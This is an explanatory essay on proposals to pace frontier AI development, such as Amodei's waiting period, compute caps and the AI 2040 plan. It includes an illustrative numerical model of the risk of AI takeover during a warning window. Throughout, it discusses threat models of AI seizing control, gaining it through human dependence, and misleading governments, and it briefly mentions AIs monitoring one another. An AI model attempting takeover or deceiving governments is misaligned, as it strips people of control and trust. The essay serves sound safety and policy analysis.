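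AI could do some of this work. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion human-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast might finish in a few years. But these AIs would have to be honest, so people would need to solve an easier version of the problem before they could safely delegate the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also expects AI to be one of the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

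Incidents can also persuade people to act. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on ways to control the pace of AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

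Public concern may not lead to laws quickly enough. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that in many cases avoiding a catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. He recommends lobbying the federal government for such a measure if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Otherwise he would concentrate on AI companies and the state of California.

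Incidents could even make a good response less likely. Clarke and Martin note that an AI that misled a government or spread false information might damage the trust and institutions people need to deal with the next problem.

### How they could raise the risk

The longer people use powerful AI, the more they may come to rely on it. In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI gains control through this reliance, without having to seize it.

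A longer window also gives thieves more time to steal models and training methods, so Christiano wants companies to improve their security before they improve their algorithms. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal.

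The main argument against slowing down is that rivals might not. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, though he is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed as risks change. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, that computing power will supply more AI researchers, so the United States could slow down and still move faster later. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls failing.

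Competition can also spread good safety practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy Anthropic's precautions because job candidates and customers value them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He thinks spreading these precautions isn't worth the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

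A pause could make later progress faster, because the world would keep building chips. Kokotajlo estimates that if a pause collapsed, companies might restart with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. The period after the pause could then be more dangerous than the one people had avoided.

Every extra month gives people more time to find a remedy, but it also gives an AI another chance to attempt a takeover. Whether the extra time reduces the risk overall depends on how likely an early takeover is and how quickly people can find a remedy.

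### An illustrative model of the warning window

A simple model, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how these two rates interact. Suppose that once the warning window opens, people have a 1 in 24 chance each month of finding a lasting remedy, such as a reliable way to make AI safe. Until they do, the risk of an early takeover is h per month. If neither has happened when the window closes, AI becomes too strong for anyone to stop, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it takes over.

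| Length of the window | Total risk if h is 1% | Total risk if h is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 47% | 51% |
| 12 months | 36% | 53% |
| 60 months | 21% | 55% |

A longer window reduces the risk in one column and increases it in the other. If the window never closed, either a remedy or a takeover would eventually come first. With a remedy rate of g, the chance that the takeover comes first is

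L = h/(g + h)

This is 19 per cent if h is 1 per cent a month, and 55 per cent if h is 5 per cent. For a window of T months, the total risk is

risk = L + (50% − L) × e^(−(g + h)T)

The risk therefore starts at 50 per cent for a window of no length and moves towards L as the window gets longer. Waiting lowers the risk if L is below 50 per cent, meaning that a remedy is more likely than a takeover to come first. The two are equally likely to come first when h is 1 in 24, or about 4.2 per cent a month, and the length of the window then doesn't affect the risk.

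That threshold depends on how likely AI would be to take over once the window closed. If the chance were 90 per cent, waiting would reduce the risk unless h was above 37.5 per cent a month. If it were 10 per cent, waiting would increase the risk once h passed about 0.5 per cent a month. People who expect superintelligence to be very dangerous by default therefore have a much stronger reason to want a slowdown, even a risky one.

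An h of 5 per cent is very high because, without a remedy, it would mean about a 45 per cent chance of takeover within a year by AI that people could supposedly still stop. Extra time is therefore more likely to help than the table's two columns might suggest, unless AI's access to critical systems grows quickly.

The model also assumes that every remedy works. Clarke and Martin worried that some would only seem to work. If one remedy in four merely hid the problem and left the same 50 per cent chance of takeover, the risk for a 60-month window with h at 1 per cent would be 30 per cent instead of 21. A long window would still be safer than a short one, but by much less.

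Neither rate would stay constant in practice. A failed takeover attempt might lead people to a remedy, while growing dependence on AI would raise h. The order in which AI takes over research and production affects both rates and the length of the window.

### Research first, or research and production together

Suppose AI automates research several years before it automates production. If AI can take over without robots, as in Christiano's 2026 scenario, people have little time to respond once research speeds up, and later progress in robotics hardly matters. If AI needs its own factories first, people have years to respond, and automated researchers could help them find a remedy while people still run the power stations.

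If AI automates research and production together, software cannot get as far ahead of production, perhaps because progress depends on new chips and real-world experience. People have a long time to respond, but during that time AI also enters factories, power grids and armies.

The table applies the model to each case. In the last row, h rises from 1 to 5 per cent after two years to represent AI's growing role in critical systems.

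| Order of events | Window | Monthly rate of early takeover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research first, and AI can take over without factories | 12 months | 1% | 36% |
| Research first, and AI needs factories to take over | 60 months | 1% | 21% |
| Research and production together | 60 months | 1%, then 5% | 29% |

On these numbers, automating research and production together is safer than the quick software route, even though it makes AI five times as dangerous in the later years. The main reason is that people find a remedy in more than half of cases before h rises. If h were higher from the beginning, the advantage would disappear. A 60-month window is safer than a 12-month window with h at 1 per cent only if h averages less than about 2.3 per cent over the 60 months.

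The result also depends on the 50 per cent chance being the same however the window closes. An AI without factories would still need people to maintain its hardware, so they might be able to take back control. If that lowered the chance from 50 to 30 per cent, the total risk in the top row would fall from 36 to 25 per cent, below the 29 per cent for automating both together.

It would therefore be most useful to know whether AI needs automated production to take over. If it does, people could let research advance first and limit the construction of robots and automated factories. If it doesn't, they would need to slow the research.

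### Amodei's waiting period

Most recent proposals target the use of AI in AI research. In November 2026, Amodei suggested that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a series of AIs from each building its successor without people understanding the changes.

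Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, and Anthropic also delayed its next model. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. It is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

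In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reached similar results for earlier milestones. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

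These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. In the illustrative model, with h at 1 per cent, adding four months to a 12-month window lowers the total risk from 36 to 33 per cent. Adding one year lowers it to 28 per cent, and adding two years lowers it to 24 per cent. With h at 5 per cent, none of these delays would lower the risk.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

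A waiting period could reduce risk by more than the delay alone would, because people could test each AI model before it could do harm inside the company. In the illustrative model, if a four-month delay also halved the monthly rate of early takeover from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the total risk would fall to 29 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed version of the rule. A company would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait might start at 10 days and eventually reach 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents or long projects, take longer to appear. The company could keep training the model during the wait. Pausing training too would give the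 company a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and algorithmic improvements would accumulate until training resumed.

### Limiting the computing power for research

A cap on research computing power could provide more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their chips and have an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then move chips from improving AI to other uses. In one example, the share used for improving AI falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

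Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

The cap would also change which work AI automates first. With more chips serving customers, AI might spread through the economy sooner. Kokotajlo would welcome that, because he thinks the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. But in the illustrative model, wider use of AI could raise the rate of early takeover, which would limit this benefit. A cap would work best if companies and governments also kept AI out of weapons and critical infrastructure that people could not run without it.

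### AI 2040

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI companies publish their research, and dozens of other companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They present the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

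AI still transforms the world. In the mid-2030s, countries pause AI development once AI outperforms top human experts, and they can extend the pause for as long as they need to make more powerful AI safe. The economy grows so fast that governments limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and everyone receives an income from the proceeds of AI.

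Under the plan, people would therefore spend years in an intermediate stage where they depend heavily on AI. To keep that stage safe, separately trained AIs would monitor one another, and outsiders could inspect how companies trained them. Kokotajlo expects about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power would be in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. The checks might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new centre.

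The plan is also meant to prevent a collapsed deal from leading to a faster race. Each country could disable data centres that the other had built since the agreement. Some of these centres might be in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. If the deal failed, both sides would lose the extra chips they had gained during the slowdown.

The plan puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. With the illustrative model's remedy rate, keeping the total risk to 15 per cent over eleven years requires an early takeover rate of no more than about 0.7 per cent a month. Whether people could keep the rate that low while AI did most of the world's work is probably the largest uncertainty in the plan.

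The deal in AI 2040 may also come too late. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that, if nobody slowed AI development much, AI would match a team of the best human researchers in 2027, two years before the deal. Lifland would now pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to stop racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Kokotajlo also thinks the United States should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.
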